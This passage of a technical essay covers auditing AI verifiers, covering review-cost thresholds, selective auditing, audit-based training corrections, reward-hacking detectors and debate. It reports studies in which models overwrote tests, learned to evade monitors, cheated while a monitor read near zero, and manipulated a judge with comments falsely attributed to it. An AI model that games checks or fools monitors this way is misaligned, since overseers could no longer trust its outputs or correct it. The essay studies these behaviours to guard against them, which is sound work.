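The audit also has to grow as the errors it is meant to find become rarer. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) simulated audits that label a random sample of failures to study one kind of failure. When that kind made up 1% of the failures, about 35% of the smaller audits contained no example of it. If a kind of failure becomes ten times rarer, auditors need about ten times as many labels to study it with the same accuracy.

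### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a review costs $20, an accepted error costs $500, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. If an output has a chance *p* of being wrong, reviewing it prevents an average loss of *p* × 0.8 × $500. The review pays for itself when

*p* > review cost / (catch rate × error cost) = 20 / (0.8 × 500) = 5%.

Among the 62 flagged outputs, 54% are wrong. Reviewing them costs $1,240 and prevents losses of about $13,400. Among the 568 unflagged outputs, 4.6% are wrong, which is just below the threshold. Reviewing them all would cost $11,360 and prevent losses of about $10,600.

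This decision is close, because without the provenance check 6.1% of the unflagged outputs would be wrong and reviewing every one would save money. The team needs the random audit to know whether the error rate is above or below the threshold. Each random check costs $20 but prevents an average loss of $18.60, so the net cost of all 57 is only about $80.

The threshold falls as errors become more expensive:

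| Cost of an accepted error | Review pays when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| $20 | Never pays |
| $100 | 25% |
| $500 | 5% |
| $5,000 | 0.5% |
| $50,000 | 0.05% |

At $5,000 per error, the team should review every output in the example. At $50,000, it could exempt a group of outputs only if fewer than one in 2,000 were wrong, and showing that would take about 6,000 checks with no errors found. If tired reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the threshold for a $500 error doubles from 5% to 10%. False alarms raise the threshold slightly, from 5% to about 5.5% if reviewers wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs and each one costs $40 to redo.

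A pipeline can also block an output without a review, which makes sense when the output is very likely to be wrong. Suppose a correct output is worth $200. Releasing an output without review then costs $500 × *p* on average, reviewing it costs $20 + $100 × *p*, and blocking it costs $200 × (1 − *p*). It is cheapest to release outputs when *p* is below 5%, review them when *p* is between 5% and 60%, and block them when *p* is above 60%. If no reviewer is available, blocking is cheaper than releasing when *p* is above about 29%.

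Aksu's framework uses a cost-based cutoff of this kind, called Chow's rule, to withhold answers whose confidence is too low. In the simulation, releasing only the most confident 20% of answers cut the error rate from 45% to below 10%. However, the simulated confidence scores were accurate by construction, and real scores are often inaccurate.

Reviewers may not have time for every review that is worth its cost. Suppose 100 of the 568 unflagged outputs took many attempts, and 12% of these are wrong, compared with 3% of the other 468. Under the 5% rule, the team should review 162 outputs, made up of the 62 flagged ones and the 100 that took many attempts. If it has time for only 100 reviews besides the random audit, it should check all the flagged outputs and 38 of the 100, which raises the effective threshold from 5% to 12%. Reviewing one more of the 100 would prevent an average loss of $48,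 so extra reviewing time is worth buying at any price below $48 per review.

When errors differ in cost, the team should rank outputs by the average loss a review would prevent. It should review an output with a 2% chance of a $10,000 error before one with a 54% chance of a $100 error. If review catches 80% of errors, the first review prevents an average loss of $160 and the second prevents $43.

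### Adjusting the threshold as audits come in

The routing rule needs each output's chance of being wrong, and a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to it. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that works even with inaccurate confidence scores. The team using it first decides what share *α* of all errors may go unaudited. Auditors then check every output with confidence below a threshold, and each of the others with probability *γ*.

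The threshold moves only when an audit finds an error. With a step size *η*, an error found in a spot check above the threshold raises it by *η*(1 − *γ* − *α*)/*γ*, and an error found below the threshold lowers it by *ηα*. If *α* is 10% and *γ* is 5%, the increase is 17*η* and the decrease is 0.1*η*. The increase is much larger because a 5% spot check finds only one in 20 of the errors above the threshold.

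Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that go unaudited differs from *α* by at most

(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / *n*,

where *n* is the expected number of errors so far. If *η* is 0.01 and *γ* is 5%, this is 12 percentage points after 1,000 errors and 1.2 points after 10,000. If *γ* is only 0.1%, the bound after 1,000 errors is 110 points, which is useless. With no spot checks at all, the threshold could never rise. Every error found would lower it, until auditors were checking almost nothing.

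The guarantee holds even if the generator adapts to earlier audits or the confidence scores are poor, though poor scores make the procedure audit more outputs than necessary. But the guarantee limits the share of errors that go unaudited, not the share of released outputs that are wrong, and it assumes that auditors catch every error they check. If they catch only 80% and 10% of errors go unaudited, 28% of errors get through (the unaudited 10% plus a fifth of the other 90%).

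### More checkers or more audits

A team with a limited budget may have to choose between adding checkers and auditing more outputs. Rajput and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of their cascade, where a simple classifier learns from the answers the verifier rejects. The simulated verifier accepts everything in a fixed region covering 70% of the inputs and judges well elsewhere.

| Remedy | Final error rate |
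|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Four verifiers with independent blind regions | 0.14 |
| Random audits of 40% of items | 0.22 |

The four verifiers helped more because the pipeline accepted an answer only if all four accepted it. An error was sure to get through only where all four blind regions overlapped. The combined false-accept rate fell from 0.76 to 0.40, which is still above 0.7⁴, or 0.24, because the verifiers sometimes accepted wrong answers outside their blind regions too. This required four verifier calls per question.

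The random audits fed true labels back into training, but most of the audited items were outside the verifier's blind spot. At the start, only about a third of the answers were errors that the verifier had accepted, so about two-thirds of the audits could not find one.

The audits also seem to have affected only training. If auditors had corrected the answers they checked before users got them, auditing a random 40% of answers would have cut the error rate from 0.25 to 0.15 without any retraining. Random audits might therefore do nearly as well as the four verifiers in a pipeline where reviewers fix what they check.

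Rajput and colleagues warn that these numbers depend on the geometry of the simulation and do not carry over to other settings. The four blind regions were independent by design, whereas real judges share many of their mistakes. Requiring all four verifiers to agree also rejects more correct outputs. If four checkers each independently accept 95% of correct outputs, together they accept only 81%. Real auditors also make mistakes, and a real verifier's blind spot changes as the generator changes.

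Rajput and colleagues suggest auditing where the verifier is least certain, but they haven't tested this. It would catch only errors that the verifier is uncertain about, and in their simulation the verifier accepts every answer in its blind region.

### Correcting the training update

Reviews and blocks stop some errors from reaching users, but training on the verifier's rewards can keep producing more. Moya and colleagues designed a method called projected audit correction, which uses audits to change the training update. Each round has six steps:

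1. The model answers a batch of prompts, the verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and the training algorithm calculates its usual update.
2. Auditors label a random share of the accepted answers as correct or wrong.
3. From the wrong answers, the algorithm estimates **e**, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters makes accepted errors more common fastest. If auditors check a quarter of the accepted answers, each error they find counts four times.
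4. From the verifier's verdicts on all the answers, the algorithm estimates **a**, the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest.
5. It removes the part of **e** that lies along **a**, which leaves **v** = **e** − ((**a** · **e**) / ‖**a**‖²) **a**.
6. It makes the usual update and also moves the parameters some distance in the direction opposite to **v**.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with **a** = (1, 0) and **e** = (3, 4). If the usual update follows **a**, acceptance grows at a rate of **a** · **a** = 1 and accepted errors grow at a rate of **a** · **e** = 3, so accepted correct answers must fall at a rate of 2.

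The fifth step gives **v** = (0, 4). Subtracting half of **v** reduces the growth of accepted errors by 0.5 × (**e** · **v**) = 8, so they decline at a rate of 5. Acceptance still grows at a rate of 1 because **v** has no component along **a**. Correct answers therefore grow at a rate of 6. If the algorithm had subtracted half of **e** instead, acceptance would have declined at a rate of 0.5.

The projection relies on the earlier assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so that any probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct answers. The correction must also be strong enough to stop the errors growing, which in the example means subtracting at least 3/16 of **v**. If **e** and **a** point in the same direction, **v** is zero and the method has no effect.

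Moya and colleagues tested the method on the digit task described earlier, in which copying a hint fools the verifier. They evaluated it on prompts they hadn't used for training and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Verifier's reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
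| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without projection, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

The improvement came from the audits, and the projection mainly sped it up. With full audits, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it, but by the end the version without it did about as well.

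Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for full audits. Each run sampled only 320 answers, so auditors still checked more than a fifth of everything the model wrote. Few teams could do that in a large training run, and the experiment doesn't show whether a much smaller share would be enough. The task was also favourable because the prompts and demonstrations encouraged one particular trick, so a few audits were enough to show how to correct the model. A verifier with many unrelated gaps would probably need many more labels. The comparison also left out the simplest alternative, setting the reward of every audited error to zero.

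### What the correction assumes about audits

The main theorem assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model produces during training. Partial coverage can work if the audited errors point in roughly the same direction as the rest. In a smaller experiment with an artificial task, auditing a small fixed set of answers left many errors, while wider coverage nearly eliminated them.

Auditors don't need to check every answer for the correction to training to be right on average, as long as they select answers at random and every accepted answer has a known, non-zero chance of an audit. Auditing only flagged outputs isn't enough, because the guarantee doesn't cover answers that auditors would never check. At very low audit rates, a single batch can push the model in the wrong direction, because each error found counts many times (100 times if auditors check 1% of answers).

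The theory also assumes the labels are exactly right. If reviewers miss a random 20% of errors, the correction becomes weaker but keeps its direction on average. If they always miss a particular kind of persuasive error, the correction does not target that kind, and training may make it more common.

False alarms do the most harm when errors are rare. In the earlier example with the better generator, most outputs that reviewers flag are correct. The correction would then push the model away from good answers, so someone should recheck every flagged answer before its label is used in training.

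### Separate labels for training and measurement

Labels used to train the generator become less independent as evidence of its correctness, like any other signal it is optimised to satisfy. The usual remedy is to keep separate sets of training labels for correcting the generator and measurement labels used only to estimate how often it is wrong.

Experiments with monitors (programs or models that look for cheating during training) support this separation. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests, and penalised answers that a monitor flagged. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its usefulness during training, because the model learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed. Stronger penalties could suppress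 cheating, but they were also more likely to teach the model to evade the monitor.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which one monitor's score was at its minimum while the model cheated in every run. It concludes that monitors used in training need a separate check of what the model does. Human reviewers could lose their independence in the same way, but these experiments did not test this.

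There is also evidence that training on a signal doesn't always ruin it. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes, and these worked at least as well as realistic monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. In the digit task, training on exact audit labels improved correctness on new prompts. The guarantee proved by Gibbs and colleagues also holds when the generator adapts to past audits, because it uses random spot checks and assumes perfect labels. As with the noisy verifiers described earlier, a signal seems to lose its value mainly when its mistakes follow a pattern that the generator can learn.

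Separating the labels also leaves fewer for training. A team that reserves 100 of its 300 labels for measurement has a third fewer to train on. None of these studies compared shared and separate labels on the same budget, so the best split is unknown.

A team needs fewer labels if it uses each one first for measurement and then for training. Reviewers label a fresh random sample from the current generator, and the team records the error rate before passing the labels to the training algorithm. This order prevents the generator from lowering its measured error rate by memorising the audited answers, but it can still gradually learn which errors the reviewers miss.

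For that reason, the team should keep a small set of labels only for measurement, never for training, and produce them through a more thorough process than the training labels. For example, a second expert could work out each answer from scratch and test it on new inputs. The team should randomly assign whole tasks to either training or measurement, because several outputs for the same task may contain the same mistake. It should also avoid using the measurement results to choose among many versions of the generator, since repeated selection leaks information just as repeated use of a held-out test does.

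## What risk remains when no independent signal exists

Every check described so far needs a person, program or event that can show whether an output is correct. For some tasks, none exists or none is available before someone has to act. A team can then work out only a range for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and giving a single figure requires an assumption about the verifier.

### When nobody can check in time

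Some tasks are too hard for the available experts to check. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. A panel of 12 referees spent about four years on the proof and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they could not certify the long computer calculations it relied on. Hales and his collaborators then wrote a version that a proof checker could verify, and finished it in 2014. AI systems face similar tasks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) mentions open-ended research, summaries of long documents and judgements about values as tasks without labels for correctness.

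For some tasks, the outcome shows whether an answer was correct, but only years later. Mirai, a model developed at MIT, estimates from a mammogram how likely a woman is to develop breast cancer within five years. Its developers could test it on old mammograms because they knew which of those women had later developed cancer. A hospital with new scanners or different patients may have to wait five years to find out whether the estimates are still accurate.

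Some decisions happen too fast for anyone to review them before they take effect. On 1 August 2012 a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff can still estimate the error rate by auditing a sample of such orders afterwards.

### What the acceptance rate leaves open

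Suppose a team knows only that its verifier accepts 65% of outputs, and believes that it accepts 95% of the correct ones. Write *A* for the acceptance rate. As before, *b* is the share of outputs that are correct, *t* the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and *f* the false-accept rate. Accepted outputs are either correct or wrong, so

*A* = *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

Solving for *b* gives *b* = (*A* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*), so the share of outputs that are wrong is (*t* − *A*)/(*t* − *f*). The verifier accepts a fraction *f* of those. Dividing by all acceptances gives

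accepted-error share = *f*(*t* − *A*) / (*A*(*t* − *f*)).

| Assumed false-accept rate | Share of all outputs that are correct | Errors among 650 accepted outputs | Accepted-error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.4% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 66.7% | 17 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 80 | 12.3% |
| 40% | 45.5% | 218 | 33.6% |
| 65% | 0% | 650 | 100% |

All five rows are consistent with the same log. Collecting more data would not rule out any of them, because even a million outputs would only narrow the estimate of the acceptance rate to within about 0.1 percentage points.

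The 95% is also an assumption, though it matters less. With a false-accept rate of 20%, the accepted-error share is 7.7% if the verifier passes 80% of correct outputs and 13.5% if it passes all of them. Because the share rises with both *t* and *f*, a team that can defend an upper limit on *f* can set *t* to 100% to get an upper limit on the share. If the team can show that the verifier accepts at most 20% of wrong outputs, then at most 13.5% of accepted outputs are wrong.

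### Borrowing a false-accept rate from easier tasks

Estimating *f* from easier tasks with known answers requires no labels from the target task, but it assumes that the verifier catches the same share of errors on the easier tasks as on the target task.

In the cascade study by Rajput and colleagues, the false-accept rate ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the student model. Putting those two values into the formula gives accepted-error shares of 6.7% and 63.5%.

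Task difficulty alone made less difference in their data. For GPT-4o-mini and the student with 7 billion parameters, the interval was 32% to 53% on hard competition problems and roughly 35% to 65% on school word problems, so the two rates may be the same. But both tasks are mathematics, and the intervals are wide enough that the rates could also differ a lot. The low rate for GPT-4.1, about 5%, is probably even less likely to carry over to other tasks. Rajput and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4.1 being able to solve most of those problems itself, which nobody can assume about a task beyond experts' ability.

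The measurement also has to use the generator's own errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites a study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. A team that tests its verifier on invented mistakes, or on another model's, could therefore greatly underestimate its miss rate.

Rajput and colleagues suggest building an expensive ensemble of models, validating it on mathematics, and then treating its verdicts as the truth on tasks that have no answer key, such as checking long factual texts. They haven't tried this. The ensemble would have to stay reliable outside mathematics, and there would be no way to confirm that it did.

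### Detectors that look for shortcuts

Another approach is to examine how the model reached its answer. Two detectors do this to look for reward hacking that doesn't show in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a detector that measures reasoning effort. TRACE cuts off the chain of thought at several points, forces the model to answer from what it has written so far, and records the average reward at each point. A model that solves the problem should need most of its reasoning to earn the reward, while a model that has copied a leaked answer can earn it almost at once. The area under the curve of reward against reasoning length is therefore larger when the model takes a shortcut.

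The experiments used planted loopholes, such as a prompt that contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number or a verifier that accepted any negative number. The F1 score measures detection quality by combining the share of flagged responses that really are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the detector flags. A detector that catches 80 of 100 shortcuts and also flags 20 honest responses has an F1 of 80%. For a model trained with leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 100% in mathematics and about 60% in programming. A language model that read the full chain of thought scored about 70% in mathematics and less than 10% in programming.

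TRACE needs no labels, but it does need a threshold, which it takes from the model's average score before training. This assumes the untrained model takes no shortcuts. If it does, the threshold is too high and the detector misses some shortcuts. The assumption isn't safe, since the small coding model in Zhang's experiment with leaky tests produced the same kinds of rewarded errors before training as after it. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a small set of examples believed to be free of loopholes, but that would rely on outside knowledge. The method also fails when the model writes no reasoning, and it works poorly on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess early.

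The other detector, GRIFT, comes from Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. It works in four steps:

1. It picks the five layers of the model that change the internal representation most and attaches a small set of adjustable parameters to each.
2. For each response, it calculates the gradient, here the direction in which those parameters would have to move to make the response more likely, and compresses it into a short vector called a fingerprint.
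3. It sorts the fingerprints into two clusters.
4. Somebody reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the shortcuts. The detector then scores every response by its distance from the two centres.

In the experiments, a strong language model stood in for the expert in the last step. GRIFT reached an F1 of around 80% on programming and logic questions, compared with about 60% for TRACE. TRACE's lead author also worked on GRIFT, so the comparison is probably fair. GRIFT did worse once more than 90% of responses were shortcuts.

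The researchers also used the detectors to filter training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before shortcuts became dominant, sampled responses with correct final answers, discarded those the detectors flagged, and trained the model on the rest. The table shows accuracy when the leaked answers no longer help.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| On clean data without loopholes | 48.4% | 36.5% |
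| With loopholes, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Then trained on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Then trained on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Then trained on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% |

GRIFT's selection did better than random selection by about 5 points in mathematics and 7 in programming, but recovered only part of the loss. In mathematics, most of the difference between 5.7% and 37.1% came from stopping early.

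GRIFT requires only 32 labels, but the labeller has to recognise a shortcut in a plausible chain of thought. If the task is beyond the available experts, there may be nobody who can. The clusters could also separate the responses by something other than honesty, such as topic, and only a competent reader would notice.

Both detectors look for shortcuts rather than errors, so they may miss a subtle mistake by a model that took no shortcut. A team also cannot estimate the share of errors from the number of flagged responses without knowing how often the detector is wrong. Moya and colleagues make the general point that the guarantees of such methods depend on what the methods observe or assume about correctness.

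### Debate between models

In a debate, one model writes an answer, a critic argues that it is wrong, and a judge decides. The hope is that a weak judge can follow an argument about a mistake it would not have found alone. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate as a way to train a model stronger than its judge.

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The same model served as both writer and critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as the judge and was not trained during the experiment. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes favoured the answer, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The baseline had no critic. Neither setup used true labels in training, and the researchers used the answer key only for evaluation.

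| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, a gain of only about 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, whereas in the baseline without one, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. A team without labels can't see where the peak is, so it wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

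The baseline model learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments falsely attributed to the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. The judge's analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A person can notice all of this without an answer key, but only by reading the transcripts.

Debate assumes that true criticism persuades the judge more often than false criticism. This assumption failed in early experiments, where the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won nearly every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they also keep a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the writer of misreading the problem. Letting the writer reply offset much of the damage.

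A team without labels could have seen in its log that the critic kept winning. It would have had more trouble choosing among word limits or deciding whether a reply was worthwhile, because those choices were based on accuracy, which is measured against labels. Kenton and colleagues also caution that persuasive but false arguments may be harder to resist on subjective questions than in mathematics, though they have not tested subjective questions.

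Even if debate works in other settings, it improves the generator without measuring its accuracy. At peak accuracy, about a quarter of the answers were still wrong, which was detectable only with the answer key.

### Limiting harm without finding the errors

A team that can't tell which outputs are wrong can still reduce how many it releases, or how much each one costs.

Allowing fewer retries helps when tasks differ in difficulty. In the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks, where the hard ones mostly pass by mistake, 1,000 tasks give these results:

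| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Wrong outputs released | Accepted-error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 35 | 10% |
| 3 | 557 | 85 | 15% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 432 | 43% |

A low limit on retries leaves more tasks unfinished. The experiments by Stroebl and colleagues support a low limit, but if all tasks are equally hard, fewer retries reduce the number of errors only by reducing the number of outputs.

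Some evidence also supports training less against the verifier. In the GRIFT experiments, the mathematics model had 30.5% accuracy when training stopped early and 5.7% after full training. But a team that stops too early loses real learning. The baseline in the debate study improved before it declined, and without labels the two phases look alike because reward rises in both. When the verifier's mistakes are random, as in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, longer training does little harm, so stopping early mostly sacrifices learning.

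Making actions reversible lowers the cost of errors that users notice in time. If the 80 accepted errors in the running example cost $500 each, they cost $40,000. If users notice half of them in time and undoing one costs $50, the total falls to $22,000. The system must then keep backups and wait before making payments, deletions or messages final. The benefit depends on how many errors users notice in time, which none of the experiments above measured.

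A hard limit on the total at stake works even when nobody notices an error. Knight Capital could have capped its loss with a program that stopped trading once its positions passed a fixed value. Such a limit will sometimes halt legitimate business on a busy day.

Staged release gives outputs to a few users before the rest, so an error that shows up quickly harms fewer people. It slows the release, and a lack of complaints in the first stage is easy to overrate. If 300 outputs bring no complaints and users would report every error, the error rate is probably below 1%. If users would report only one error in ten, the same result supports an upper limit of only about 10%. A trial of a few weeks provides almost no information about an error that takes five years to appear.

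A team can't test confidence scores without labels, but it can abstain (decline to answer) on whole types of task where the verifier accepts few outputs. If the verifier behaves as in the running example, 2.3% of accepted outputs are wrong on a type of task where it accepts 87.5% of outputs, and 65.5% are wrong on a type where it accepts 27.5%. Withholding outputs of the second type would avoid 180 errors per 1,000 outputs and lose 95 correct ones. This reasoning assumes that *f* and *t* are the same for both types of task. If hard tasks have a low acceptance rate because the verifier is stricter on them, the team throws away good work.

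Finally, a team can store the pipeline's outputs and compare them with real outcomes once those are known. This is the only measure in the list that produces an independent signal. The outcomes can reveal hidden errors, as the answer key did in the cascade study. But they arrive late, often after a new generator has replaced the one that produced the outputs. They can also be incomplete. For example, a bank that uses a model to screen loan applications never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

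### Whether to deploy anyway

People who favour deployment can point out that the limits on what can be learned from a verifier's log are worst-case results, and that knowledge of the task can remove them. A team may have years of experience with similar tasks. Few ordinary products have a proven error rate, and refusing to deploy withholds correct outputs from people who would benefit from them.

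The opposing view is that nobody can confirm a new task is similar in the way that matters. A verifier's false-accept rate can change with the generator, as it did in the cascade study, and the team won't see it. One blind spot can also let the same error into thousands of outputs. On this view, high-stakes uses should wait until somebody can check a sample independently.

How much the two sides really disagree depends on the cost of an error. If a correct output is worth $200 and an accepted error costs $500, as before, releasing without review pays as long as fewer than 29% of accepted outputs are wrong. With an acceptance rate of 65% and *t* at 95%, this holds for any false-accept rate below about 36%. The team doesn't need to know the exact rate, and past experience could plausibly establish that it is below this limit.

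If an error costs $50,000, at most 0.4% of accepted outputs can be wrong, which requires a false-accept rate below 0.8%. Neither a rate borrowed from other tasks nor a detector with an F1 of 80% is nearly precise enough to support this, and debate gives no error rate at all. Experience with similar tasks is therefore a reasonable basis for deployment when errors do little harm or can be reversed, but waiting is better when a single error would do severe, irreversible harm. The hardest cases are those where waiting would also lead to deaths or large financial losses. The team then has to compare two uncertain losses, and it should at least state the assumption that decides between them.

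### What a residual-risk statement should contain

A residual-risk statement tells the people who approve or rely on a pipeline what nobody has been able to check. It should contain:

1. The versions of the generator and verifier, the types of task, and the dates that the statement covers.
2. The number of outputs and the acceptance rate, including retries.
3. A range for the accepted-error share, with the values of *f* and *t* behind each end and the source of each value.
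4. The kinds of error that no check would catch, as far as anyone knows them.
5. The cost of an error, who bears it, whether anyone can undo it, and the largest loss if many outputs share the same error.
6. The measures that limit harm, and what each one assumes.
7. The date or event that will provide an independent signal, and who will check it.
8. The conditions under which the team will stop the pipeline or withdraw the statement. A new generator should be one of them.

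For the running example, the third and fifth items might read as follows:

The verifier accepted 650 of 1,000 outputs. If it accepts 95% of correct outputs, between 17 and 218 of the 650 are wrong. The lower figure uses a false-accept rate of 5%, measured on easier tasks. The upper figure uses 40%, which the team chose as a cautious limit. Nobody has measured the rate on these tasks, and it could exceed 40%. At $500 per error, the expected loss is between about $8,000 and $109,000, which customers would bear.
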